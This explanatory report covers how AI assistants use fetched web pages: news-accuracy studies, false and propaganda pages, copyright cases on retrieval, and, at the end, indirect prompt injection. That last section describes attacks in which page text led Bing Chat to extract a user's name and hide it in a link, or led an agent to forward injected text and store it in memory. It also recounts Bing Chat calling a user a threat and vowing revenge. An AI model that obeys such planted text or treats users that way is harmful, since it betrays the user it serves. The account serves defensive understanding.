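Automated scoring can't easily detect when an answer leaves out essential context or presents a joke as fact, so some studies have journalists rate answers instead. The largest is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, produced with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 30 news questions, and their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

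The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20%. Gemini had significant issues in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing, while the other three assistants had them in 30% to 37% of theirs. In one answer to Radio France, Gemini used a satirical radio segment as evidence on whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute. Its link for the segment led to a video from a British newspaper.

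The 45% includes answers with correct facts but missing links, although people often quote it as an error rate. The 20% for accuracy is closer to the share of answers most readers would call wrong. The evaluators also worked for organisations that want more control over how assistants use their content. Even so, in the BBC's own results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in its first test to 37% in the new round a few months later.

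Tests from 2026 differ on which assistant is most accurate. Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* gives accuracy scores of 91.1% for ChatGPT, 75.4% for Gemini, 58.9% for Claude and 57.1% for Grok. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues a few months earlier, Grok and Claude both scored at least 90%, and GPT-5 scored 85%.

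The scoring probably explains much of the gap. A multiple-choice question tests one fact, whereas a long answer about an election may contain twenty facts and is counted as having an error if any of them is wrong. The product versions and topics also differed. Neither ranking is a good reason to choose one assistant over another. Like the EBU, Forum AI found that assistants have trouble with fast-moving stories. It measured an error rate of 44% on breaking news and 26% on questions whose answers don't change.

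A mistake in the user's question can also cause the assistant to answer wrongly. Suzgun and colleagues changed one detail in questions about real events and added the option "insufficient information to answer". One question asked who the six survivors of an avalanche were, and one option was the BBC's description of the nine victims. The four chatbots they tested had scored between 88% and 96% before the changes. Afterwards, accuracy fell to 70% for Grok 4, 46% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 19% for GPT-5. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64% of the time.

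The researchers designed these questions to mislead, so the results overstate how often an ordinary slip of memory would cause an error. But detecting a false premise doesn't guarantee a right answer. Claude detected 78% of the false premises, compared with Grok's 59%, yet scored lower than Grok because it often failed to find the correct fact or chose the wrong option.

### When a page contradicts the model's training

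A fetched page may give a different answer from the one a model learned in training. For news, the model should usually use the page's answer, since the officeholder or the price may have changed. But relying on the page also means the model can repeat its errors.

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested how five models handle such conflicts. He took 450 questions about stable facts, such as who directed a film, and put a one-sentence false answer before each question. In a second version, the model first answered from memory and then saw the false sentence, introduced as a new source that disagreed. In a third, which used 100 of the questions, he told the model to rely on its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer:

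| Model | False sentence alone | After its own answer, obscure facts | After its own answer, well-known facts | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 95% | 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 95% | 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 95% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 64% | 43% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 85% | 54% | 51% |

Without the false sentence, the models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly, so they would have gotten many wrong anyway. But Claude and GPT-5.5 also accepted nearly 99% of the false sentences about the best-known subjects, so lack of knowledge is only part of the explanation. These two and Gemini defer to the text by default, but the last column shows that they could usually reject the false answer when told to.

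These results don't transfer directly to fetching. The false sentence was part of the user's own message and named no source, so a model might reasonably have treated it as something the user wanted it to assume. When an assistant fetches, it normally receives a whole page labelled with its address, and often several pages that disagree. An instruction to ignore documents would also defeat the purpose of fetching this morning's news.

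Assistants sometimes make the opposite mistake and override what they found with their own reasoning or earlier beliefs. Suzgun and colleagues attributed 8.2% of the errors in their news test to this. For Gemini 3 Pro, the share was 21.2%.

Whether a false passage is relevant to the question seems to matter more than how it is written. *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a relevant false passage lowered accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points, depending on the model and task. Irrelevant passages, true or false, changed accuracy by at most 6 points, with one exception. Rewriting the false passage in different styles, whether plain or persuasive, made little difference.

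### False pages among true ones

In a real search, a false page appears alongside others. For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with a total of 15,476 articles about invented people, companies and events, so that models could not answer from memory. The models could search and read without limit. In half of the runs, the researchers placed one false article at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2% in those runs.

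The true articles were still available, and several of them supported the right answer, while the false claim usually appeared only once. The models rarely searched further when sources conflicted, and their confidence stayed high when they were wrong. All six models were from OpenAI, which has since replaced them, and the false article was written for the exact topic of the question, so this is close to a worst case. It still shows why someone might try to get a page to the top of an assistant's search results.

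The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, estimated that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about false claims the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims 33% of the time, and seven cited the network's articles, according to The Daily Declaration's *Sobering Study Uncovers Russian Propaganda in AI Chatbots* (2025).

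Alyukov and colleagues found a much smaller effect in *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?* (2025). They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning. They argue that chatbots cite the network mainly when they can find little else on a subject, and that this is weak evidence of successful manipulation. Both results can be right, because NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already promoting, which helps to find failures but is a poor way to estimate how often users encounter them.

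Giving chatbots access to the live web had mixed effects in NewsGuard's regular audits. beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time* reports that they repeated false claims in 18% of answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over the same period, refusals fell from 31% to zero, which NewsGuard links to web access. Acceptable answers, which neither refused nor repeated the claim, also rose, from 51% to 65%, because the chatbots had stopped refusing.

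By the summer of 2026, chatbots were doing better than ordinary search results on this kind of question. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about 15 recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran. Half of the questions assumed the falsehood was true, such as one that asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. On average, six chatbots corrected the falsehood about three quarters of the time, and they left it unchallenged less often than the first page of search results did.

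The comparison favored the search engines, because a results page passed if it had one relevant link that did not repeat the falsehood, even if the user might have clicked on another. The AI summaries above the search results did worse than the chatbots, and Bing's failed more than half the time. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context. Some of these answers did include a warning, but in one from Meta AI it came in the sixth paragraph, after the false story.

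Sources still affected the result. Claude cited state-aligned sites more often when it failed than when it succeeded. NPR also reports that a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found more inaccurate answers where doubtful sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce. This supports Alyukov and colleagues' explanation of the Pravda results.

The language of the question may matter for the same reason. When NPR's testers asked in English how many people had signed a petition against Taiwan's president, ChatGPT warned that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media. When NewsGuard asked DeepSeek a similar question in Mandarin, DeepSeek cited the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed.

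### Pages written to be picked up

Like propagandists, companies have a reason to influence which pages AI assistants use, because they want their products recommended. Marketers call adapting pages for this purpose generative engine optimisation, after search engine optimisation. In *GEO* (2024), Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote web pages in several ways and measured how prominently AI-generated answers used them. Adding quotations, statistics and references raised a page's prominence by up to 40%, while repeating keywords, an old trick for search engines, did little. These changes could make a page more useful if the statistics were real, but an answer engine can't easily check whether they are.

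BBC reporter Thomas Germain showed in February 2026 that a false page written in 20 minutes can mislead some AI assistants. His article, published on his own website, ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and cited a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it, though Claude did not. The page contained no hidden instructions to the model, but it was the only page on the subject, so a search could find nothing to contradict it.

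## Copyright in the fetched page and in the answer

An answer that follows its source closely is usually more accurate, but it may also copy more of the source's wording. Copyright protects an author's expression (the choice and arrangement of words) but not facts. For example, anyone may repeat that a museum closes on Mondays, but an assistant that rewrites a critic's review of the museum sentence by sentence may need permission.

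When a service fetches a page for the model, it copies the whole page, and the answer may then repeat part of the text to the user. Most of the famous lawsuits against AI companies are mainly about training, which involves different copies, so a ruling that training is legal would not settle whether fetching is legal.

People often quote legal documents about fetching as if they were all judgments. Several are one side's arguments, or advice that a court can ignore:

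| Date | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | US Copyright Office's report on AI training | an agency's view, which courts may reject |
| November 2025 | Advance Local Media v. Cohere (New York) | a ruling that publishers' claims can go ahead, with no finding that Cohere infringed |
| December 2025 | Ziff Davis v. OpenAI (New York) | a ruling that dismissed a claim about robots.txt |
| July 2026 | Google v. SerpApi (California) | a ruling that dismissed Google's complaint but let Google refile |
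| September 2026 | summary judgment motions in the OpenAI litigation (New York) | the parties' own arguments |
| October 2026 | the Wikimedia Foundation's brief in the same litigation | an outsider's argument |
| November 2026 | Advocate General Szpunar's opinion in Like Company v Google (EU) | advice that does not bind the Court of Justice |

### Fair use and the press publishers' right

In the United States, copying without permission is lawful if it is fair use. The Copyright Act lists four factors, which a judge weighs together. When an assistant fetches a news article, each side has something to say on all four:

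| Factor | For the publisher | For the AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | the answer informs readers, just as the article does, and the service is commercial | the service picks out what one user asked about, often from many pages |
| Nature of the work | good reporting takes creative choices | news is largely factual, so copyright protects it less |
| Amount used | the fetcher copies the whole page | the user may see only a sentence or two |
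| Effect on the market | readers stop visiting, and publishers could have sold a licence | losing a reader who only wanted a fact is not a harm that copyright recognises |

Two decisions by the federal appeals court in New York, which bind the judges in the OpenAI and Cohere cases, show how much a copyright ruling can depend on what the user receives. In Authors Guild v. Google (2015), the court held that Google could scan whole books to make them searchable and show short snippets. It considered a student who wants to know when Franklin Roosevelt caught polio, finds the year in a snippet and no longer needs the book. The author may lose a sale, but the court did not count that as harm under copyright because the student took only a fact.

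Unlike Google, TVEyes lost its copyright case (Fox News v. TVEyes, 2018). It recorded television broadcasts, let subscribers search them and played clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that searching broadcasts was a new and useful purpose, but ruled against TVEyes because subscribers could watch nearly everything they wanted from Fox without Fox being paid. An assistant that gives the museum's opening hours resembles Google's snippets, while one that retells a whole investigation is closer to TVEyes.

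EU copyright law has no general fair use defence. It grants specific rights and lists exceptions to them. One exception allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of works, if the user has lawful access to them. Commercial users can rely on this exception unless the owner has reserved the right to mine the work.

Since 2019, EU law has also given press publishers a separate right over the online use of their publications by internet companies. It exists alongside the journalists' copyright, lasts for two years and does not cover links or very short extracts. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled on this right in May 2026 in a case brought by Meta. It held that Italy may be able to give its communications regulator a role in applying the right, with some caveats (Rosati, 2026, *Italian transposition of press publishers’ right may be compatible with EU law*). The judgment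 is binding, but it was not about chatbots.

### Copying the page into the system

American copyright law ignores copies that exist only for a moment. In 2008 the federal appeals court in New York held that data passing through a cable company's buffer for about a second did not count as a copy. Fetched pages last longer, since their text stays in the context window while a conversation continues, and stored copies can last for days. An AI company could still argue that a page it discards at once does not count as a copy, but it will usually need to rely on fair use.

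The companies have a good argument that they must copy the whole page to find the facts in it. In Sega v. Accolade (1992), a federal appeals court in California let a software company copy entire Sega games to learn how to make its own games run on Sega's console. The copying was the only way to reach information that copyright didn't protect. A fetcher that downloads the museum's page to find the Sunday hours does something similar. The argument is weaker if the answer repeats the page's wording, since the company has taken more than facts.

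The US Copyright Office was less favourable to the companies in its May 2025 report. It considered retrieval-augmented generation less likely to be transformative (to give the copied work a new purpose) when the output summarises or abridges the retrieved articles than when it provides links. This view also depends on what the output contains, so it does little to help a publisher whose page supplied one short fact.

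The Wikimedia Foundation argues that training ChatGPT's models was probably fair use, but that fetching pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. It makes this argument in a brief that it asked to file on 29 October 2026 in the New York litigation against OpenAI, as described in *Wikimedia asks judge to rule ChatGPT's web retrieval is not fair use* (Rijo, 2026). Wikimedia also argues that downloading a page is not, by itself, a "use" that copyright law should regulate. The publishers disagree with this because they want to hold OpenAI liable from the moment it acquires a page.

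Wikimedia filed in support of neither side, but it has its own interest. Anyone may reuse Wikipedia's text if they credit it and release any adapted version under the same licence. If fetching were fair use, an assistant could ignore both conditions. Complying with them would cost an AI company far less than meeting the demands of a newspaper that depends on subscriptions.

The litigation combines several cases, including The New York Times' suit against OpenAI and Microsoft. On 4 September 2026 both companies and five news organisations asked Judge Sidney Stein for summary judgment, a decision made without a trial when the important facts are not in dispute. He had not ruled by early November. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works. At the legal minimum of $750 a work, damages could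 reach $8.1 billion, although a court might count a whole issue of a newspaper as one work.

OpenAI argues that fair use has driven innovation for decades and that the Times wants "an undeserved payday". On 30 October the company published excerpts from 20 briefs that support fair use for training, including one from the US government. In one, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues that works used in training "are not copied to be consumed or distributed" but analysed. Several briefs include arguments against market dilution, the theory that AI output can harm authors by flooding the market even if it copies nobody's words.

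These arguments about training are serious, but they apply only partly to fetching. Training takes only small statistical adjustments from each page, whereas a fetch gives the model one article to answer from. The Google Books and Sega decisions give OpenAI and Microsoft stronger support on fetching than these arguments do. The companies can also cite the public benefit of assistants that read current pages and the difficulty of agreeing a licence with every site a user might ask about.

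Maciej Szpunar, an advocate general who advises the EU's Court of Justice, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, the first generative AI case to reach the Court (Szpunar, 2026). According to the opinion's headings, fetching an article to ground an answer is an "online use" of it, so the press publishers' right can apply, and the copies the system makes along the way are legally relevant or free "depending on the circumstances".

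Whether a chatbot's use of an article infringes copyright depends on how the chatbot reached the article and what its answer takes from it, according to *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union on the Advocate General's opinion. On that reading, a service may download an openly available article and repeat the facts in it. Stored copies might be harder to defend. EU law exempts temporary copies only if they are transient or incidental and have no economic value of their own, so a page that a service keeps for three days to answer other people's questions may not qualify.

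Szpunar considers the training questions hypothetical in this case, but adds that the text and data mining exception generally permits training. Natalia Lener-Bobek, a lawyer quoted in Rzeczpospolita's *Chatbot streścił artykuł o delfinach. Spór o prawa wydawców przed TSUE* (2026), understands him to exclude live fetching from that exception. If she is right, he and Wikimedia distinguish training from fetching in much the same way, although they reason from different laws.

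### When an answer copies the article

The publisher in the EU case, Like Company, runs balatonkornyeke.hu, a free, ad-funded Hungarian site about Lake Balaton. *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* (Rijo, 2026) describes the only example the publisher gave. On 21 July 2023 the site reported that Kozsó, a Hungarian singer, had wanted for more than 20 years to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. Someone later asked Gemini to summarise the article in Hungarian.

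Gemini described a special pool on the Tihany peninsula, 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, that would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water. It added that critics feared for the dolphins and the environment. The article mentioned no pool, measurements or critics. The invented figures are also inconsistent, since a full pool of that size would hold 1,875 cubic metres.

Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* points out that copies made for training are very unlikely to have caused the alleged infringement. Szpunar presumes that Gemini used the publisher's articles when it answered, but the detail about the pool suggests that Gemini either misread this article or never received its full text.

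Under Szpunar's test, an answer that only repeats the facts in an article does not infringe copyright. An answer can infringe, even as a paraphrase, if it reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original. If Gemini's answer had contained only the fact that a singer wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, it would not have infringed under this test. If it had followed the article closely, with the same details in the same order and many of the same phrases, the publisher might have had a claim.

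The dolphin answer does not appear to meet the test. It shares the singer's plan with the article, but that plan is a fact, and the pool can't have been copied because the article doesn't mention one. Inventing the pool made the answer worse for the reader, though it also lowered Google's copyright risk. However, Like Company says that Gemini gave an extensive summary with fragments of its article, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Summary of the request for a preliminary ruling* (2025) describes the dispute as being about "partially identical" text. The Hungarian court will have to decide what Gemini took from the article.

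Publishers also have a right to control whether their articles are made available to the public. Szpunar considers that a chatbot generally infringes this right when its answers about a publication repeatedly and recognisably reuse the publication's expression. Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on copyright rules applying to AI chatbot* (2025) reports that Google had argued that Gemini reached no "new public" (which EU case law sometimes requires), that its output was largely facts and other unprotected material, and that it made no identical copies. At the hearing in March 2026, Google's lawyer conceded that a statistical system can't completely rule out reproducing existing text, but said there was no evidence that this had happened in the case, Hong reported for Courthouse News.

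Some scholars would place fewer limits on chatbots. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (2026), an academic study funded by Google, concludes that short summaries in new words fall outside the press publishers' right. This is close to Szpunar's position on summaries of facts, and the disagreement is mostly about close paraphrase.

A journalist who sued for infringement of ordinary copyright might have an easier case than Like Company, which relies only on the publishers' right. Verfassungsblog (2025) notes that the Court of Justice held in an earlier case, Infopaq, that as few as eleven words can count as a reproduction if they reflect the author's originality. An answer that repeated eleven such words could therefore count as a reproduction even if readers still had good reason to open the article.

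Szpunar's opinion does not bind the Court, although the judges follow most such opinions. The Polish newspaper Rzeczpospolita expects a judgment in 2027. The European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars, has urged the judges to be cautious. The judges could adopt a narrower test or leave more of the questions to the Hungarian court.

American judges ask the same questions in a different order, starting with whether the answer is substantially similar to the article's protected expression. If it is, the AI company can still win by proving fair use. Whether the answer replaces the article matters mainly at that second stage. Szpunar makes replacement part of the definition of copying, so an EU publisher would have to address it from the start.

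The most relevant American ruling on summaries so far is Advance Local Media v. Cohere. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, The Atlantic and The Guardian, sued Cohere, a Canadian AI company. They complained of word-for-word copies and of "substitutive summaries", which they said followed the articles' wording, structure and style closely enough to replace the articles. Cohere asked the court to dismiss the claim about summaries, arguing that its summaries conveyed facts in a different style.

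In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon refused to dismiss the publishers' claim against Cohere, because she found their examples of its output similar enough to their articles for the claim to continue. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so she didn't decide whether Cohere had infringed or rule on fair use. In April 2025 Judge Stein had dismissed a claim by the Center for Investigative Reporting over ChatGPT's bulleted summaries, because they had too little in common with the original articles. The two rulings are compatible, since a bulleted list of facts takes less from an article than a retelling in the same order and tone.

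The Cohere case also shows what an American publisher might do about a false answer attributed to it, such as one that invents a dolphin pool. The publishers complained that Cohere's model had made up articles and attributed them to real newspapers, which can damage a publisher even if the articles copy nothing. They sued over this under trademark law, which protects a name from misleading use, and McMahon allowed that claim to continue too.

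### Evidence that answers replace visits

Internal documents from the OpenAI litigation, unsealed in September 2026, contain unusually direct evidence that chatbots keep readers away from news sites. Microsoft compared how often users clicked through to The New York Times and the Daily News from its search engine, Bing, and from its chatbot, Copilot. *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) reports that the rate was 83% to 93% lower in Copilot.

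Executives said much the same. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that OpenAI's products were "largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified that chatbot conversations had substituted for visits to the underlying source. Another Microsoft executive described a "doom loop" that would hurt both the web and the company's own models.

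This evidence is more convincing than a publisher's own estimate because it comes from the defendants, who had no reason to exaggerate the problem. But the publishers chose which emails to quote. A lower click-through rate also doesn't show how many visits a site lost, because some people ask Copilot questions they would never have typed into a search engine, and others would have found the answer in Bing's results without clicking.

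The evidence also leaves the legal question partly open. In the Roosevelt example, the author lost a reader but had no claim. Likewise, if most Copilot users stay away from the Times because the chatbot has told them a score or a date, copyright offers the newspaper no remedy, however much advertising income it loses. The loss counts when the answer replaced the article by copying its expression. Comparing whole websites cannot separate losses caused by copying from losses caused by sharing facts. That would require comparing visits after close retellings with visits after bare facts.

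Courts have used click-through rates before. In Associated Press v. Meltwater (2013), a New York judge ruled against a service that sent its clients excerpts from news articles. She treated the clients' low click-through rate as a sign that the excerpts were replacing the articles. But Meltwater copied the excerpts word for word, so she did not have to separate visits lost because the excerpts gave clients the facts from visits lost because they gave clients the articles' wording.

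Szpunar had less evidence. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, Schrepel (2026) counted 34 points in Szpunar's opinion that make assumptions about the market, 18 of them without a source. One is that chatbot answers may create synergy with the press instead of replacing it. The only figure cited for any of the 34 is a marketing site's statistic on searches that end without a click, which Google disputes. Szpunar could still be right about the law, but the Court would be unwise to rely on his assumptions about how readers behave.

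### Robots.txt, paywalls and consent

A publisher may have a legal claim over how the fetcher got the page, even if the answer copies nothing. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law, prohibits bypassing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Publishers have tried to use this rule against AI companies that ignore robots.txt.

Ziff Davis, which publishes PCMag and CNET, made that claim against OpenAI, and Judge Stein dismissed it in December 2025. He reasoned that robots.txt is a request to stay away and doesn't block programs, much as a "keep off the grass" sign doesn't fence in a lawn. Ziff Davis could still pursue its claims about copying. The judge's reasoning seems to apply to any fetcher that ignores robots.txt.

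A firewall or login page has a better chance of qualifying because it does keep visitors out. Some paywalls fall in between because the site sends the whole article to every visitor and uses a script to hide most of it. A fetcher that doesn't run scripts can receive the full text without trying to bypass anything. OpenAI could argue that such a paywall doesn't effectively control access, and the publisher could reply that it stops nearly every human reader.

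Getting past a paywall may also weaken a fair use defence, because the source of a copy can matter. In June 2025 a California judge held that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that keeping pirated books in a permanent library was not. A publisher could make a similar argument about articles from behind a paywall. The headline of Davies and Guaglione's article quotes the view that getting past a paywall "eviscerates" the defence, which is probably too strong, since no single consideration decides fair use.

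An assistant can also obtain a page's text without visiting the publisher's site, by buying copied search results. SerpApi sells copies of Google's results. Google sued SerpApi under the DMCA for bypassing its protections, and a California judge dismissed the complaint in July 2026. Law360's *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now* reports that the complaint failed because Google had not plausibly alleged that its protection system acted with the authority of the owners of the copyrighted content in its results. Google may file an amended complaint.

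Reddit's lawsuit against SerpApi, Perplexity and others depends on the same barrier. According to *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (Masnick, 2026), Reddit claims that SerpApi took Reddit content from Google's results and let companies such as Perplexity use it. Reddit says in its complaint that it published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity was repeating the contents within hours. If true, this is good evidence of how Perplexity got the text, but it doesn't establish that anyone broke the DMCA.

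Masnick, who opposes these lawsuits as a threat to the open web, objects that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts and that SerpApi copied from Google, not from Reddit. The first objection may not defeat Reddit's claim, because the DMCA lets anyone injured by a violation sue. But Reddit also faces the question of whether Google's barrier operates on behalf of the people who wrote the posts, and Google's complaint failed on the same question.

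Szpunar gives technical barriers more weight in the EU. A chatbot that unlawfully gets around an effective measure, such as a paywall, to reach an article can infringe the publisher's right even if its answer contains only facts. Kitson (2026), in *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach*, and Rijo both present this as a separate route to infringement. The Court's press release does not mention robots.txt, which probably doesn't count as an "effective" measure because programs can ignore it. A firewall that rejects a named fetcher seems much more likely to qualify. Cloudflare accuses Perplexity of returning under another name after such a refusal. Under Szpunar's test, that accusation would be more serious than a complaint about robots.txt alone.

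Google also argued that a publisher who leaves articles open to its crawler has implicitly agreed to their use in Gemini. Szpunar rejected this. Schrepel explains that the same Google bots collect pages for search and for the chatbot, so blocking them may affect how a site appears in search results. Leaving a site open under those conditions is poor evidence of consent. Google says it gives publishers extensive controls and the ability to opt out.

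Szpunar also concludes that his rules would leave publishers "in a strong bargaining position", because chatbots need their articles to answer questions about the news. Schrepel thinks this contradicts what Szpunar says about consent. If a publisher blocks Google, it risks losing most of its readers, while Google can answer from another newspaper. The European Publishers Council makes a similar complaint, and the European Commission was already investigating Google's conduct.

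Schrepel's argument is convincing for Google, but only half of it applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, because a publisher can block their fetchers without affecting its place in Google's results. The half that still applies is that an assistant can often find the same facts on another site, as Claude did in the BBC news test. A publisher can therefore demand payment for access to exclusive reporting, but has little it can charge for if it mostly covers the same events as everyone else.

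### Who is responsible for the copy

When an answer infringes copyright, the user who asked for it, the developer who built the assistant and the company that runs the model may all have contributed. Szpunar puts the responsibility mainly on the chatbot's provider. In his view, the provider is liable if infringement is inherent in its business model, or if it has not taken adequate measures to counter infringement credibly and effectively. He thinks Google seems to have taken appropriate measures. Under this test, Google could escape liability for an occasional answer that copies too much, but a service designed to republish articles would be liable.

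A court in Munich was stricter in November 2025. It held OpenAI responsible for ChatGPT's reproduction of song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorised in training. OpenAI had argued that users were responsible because their prompts produced the output, but the court rejected this because simple prompts had been enough. The case did not involve fetching, and other courts need not follow the ruling because it came from a court of first instance.

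Under American copyright law, it matters who made the copy. In the 2008 buffer case, the New York appeals court also held that customers who pressed "record" on a remote video recorder made the copies, not the cable company that owned the machine. An AI company could likewise argue that a user who pastes in an address and asks for the article's text makes the copy. That argument would be weaker when the user asks an open question and the model chooses ten pages to read. The Supreme Court was less generous to the service provider in 2014, when it ruled that Aereo, which streamed television over the internet, was itself performing the programmes even though each customer chose what to watch.

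In 2024, Microsoft compared the New York Times' lawsuit with Hollywood's attempt to ban the video recorder, which the Supreme Court rejected in 1984 because the machine had many lawful uses. The comparison works well as a defence against the claim that Microsoft is to blame when a user sets out to extract an article. It works less well for an ordinary Copilot answer, because a video recorder did not choose the programme or summarise it.

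Publishers can also accuse a company of helping someone else to infringe. The publishers suing Cohere did so, and McMahon let that claim continue as well. They could still win on that claim if a court decides that the user made the copy.

In August 2026, the appeals court in California considered a related question under the federal hacking law, which covers unauthorised access to computers. It held that an AI agent does not itself "access" a website, and that a person must have done so. Masnick (2026) observes in *Ninth Circuit* that the difficult part is working out which person. The ruling doesn't decide who makes a copy under copyright law, but a judge deciding that question would face much the same difficulty if a user wrote the question, a developer's software passed it on and an AI company's server requested the page.

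## How text on a fetched page can act as an instruction

When an assistant fetches a page, its model reads text that a stranger wrote. That text is usually just information, but anyone who can edit the page or post a comment on it can include instructions for AI assistants. If the model follows them, the stranger has steered an assistant that was working for someone else. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct prompt injection, where the attacker types to the assistant.

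Suppose the museum's visitor page has a comments section, and one comment tells AI assistants to send people to a rival museum. A person looking up the Sunday hours would see that another visitor wrote the comment and ignore it. A model may not reliably distinguish the comment from the museum's own text, so it may follow the instruction.

### Why a model can mistake page text for a request

A model receives its whole context, including the developer's instructions, the user's question and the fetched page, as one sequence of tokens. The assistant's software adds markers that show where each part begins and where it came from. Developers train models to follow the user's requests and to treat tool results as information. This behavior is learned, and because every token passes through the same network, no separate mechanism stops a sentence on a web page from affecting the reply as a sentence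 from the user would.

SQL injection is a similar problem in older software, but it has a better solution. In an SQL injection attack, someone types database commands into a web form and a poorly written program runs them. Programmers prevent this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the database never interprets the contents as a command. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent safeguard, because they only predict the next token. He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that people without authority can trick it into using its authority for them.

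Because models learn the distinction from examples, they can learn the wrong cue. *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025) reports that models partly recognised a developer's instructions by how close they were to the start of the text. As the researchers inserted more empty tokens before a key instruction, the models gradually stopped treating it as one.

Style can also mislead a model about where text came from. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the internal activity of four open models. The models read identical web text under different markers, so the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then relabelled users' messages from real conversations as tool output. The probe still gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that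 it came from a tool.

Ye and colleagues also tested whether this confusion predicts what a model does. They added the same request, to send out a private file, to randomly chosen web pages, varied the wording around it, and had an agent summarise each page. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the probe scored the request as least like a user's message, and 70% when it scored the request as most like one. The wording may have influenced the agent in other ways. The largest model they probed has about 120 billion parameters, so the strongest commercial models may be better at distinguishing the parts of their context.

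Some researchers are trying to build the distinction between data and instructions into the model itself. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) mathematically rotates the numbers that represent each data token, so that data and instructions enter the network in different forms. Models with this change did better on tests of prompt injection. They still have to learn in training what the difference means, so the method doesn't guarantee that they won't follow instructions found in data.

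### The first demonstrations, and Bing Chat reading about itself

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the usual worry was users typing malicious input. In *Not what you've signed up for* (February 2023), Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues gave the first full account of attacks through retrieved text. They tested Bing Chat and a mock assistant they built on OpenAI's models, with tools for searching, fetching and email. To avoid putting hostile text on the public web, they used a feature of Microsoft's Edge browser that let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open.

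In one demonstration, the page contained an instruction to find out the user's real name, but no script for doing so. Bing Chat asked friendly questions about the user's work, learned the name, and then offered a link with the name hidden in it. In others, the mock assistant forwarded the injected text to everyone in an address book, or saved it in long-term memory and was influenced by it again in a later session. Greshake and colleagues also noticed that Bing Chat blocked some requests when a user typed them but accepted them from a page. The demonstrations showed that these attacks were possible but did not measure how often they would work.

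A page can change a model's behaviour without giving it any orders, as happened with Bing Chat. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich, persuaded Bing Chat to reveal its confidential instructions and posted about this on Twitter. He later asked it for its honest opinion of him, and *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces the exchange. Bing Chat searched the web for his name and for itself, and mentioned his posts in its reply. It called him "a potential threat to my integrity and safety" and said that its rules mattered more than not harming him.

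A reporter for Tom's Hardware got similar replies without injection. When he asked about news coverage of Bing Chat's weaknesses, it dismissed an article as a hoax and talked about suing several publications. Axios' *Bing chatbot's freakouts show AI's wild side* (2023) describes another conversation, in which Bing Chat vowed revenge on von Hagen.

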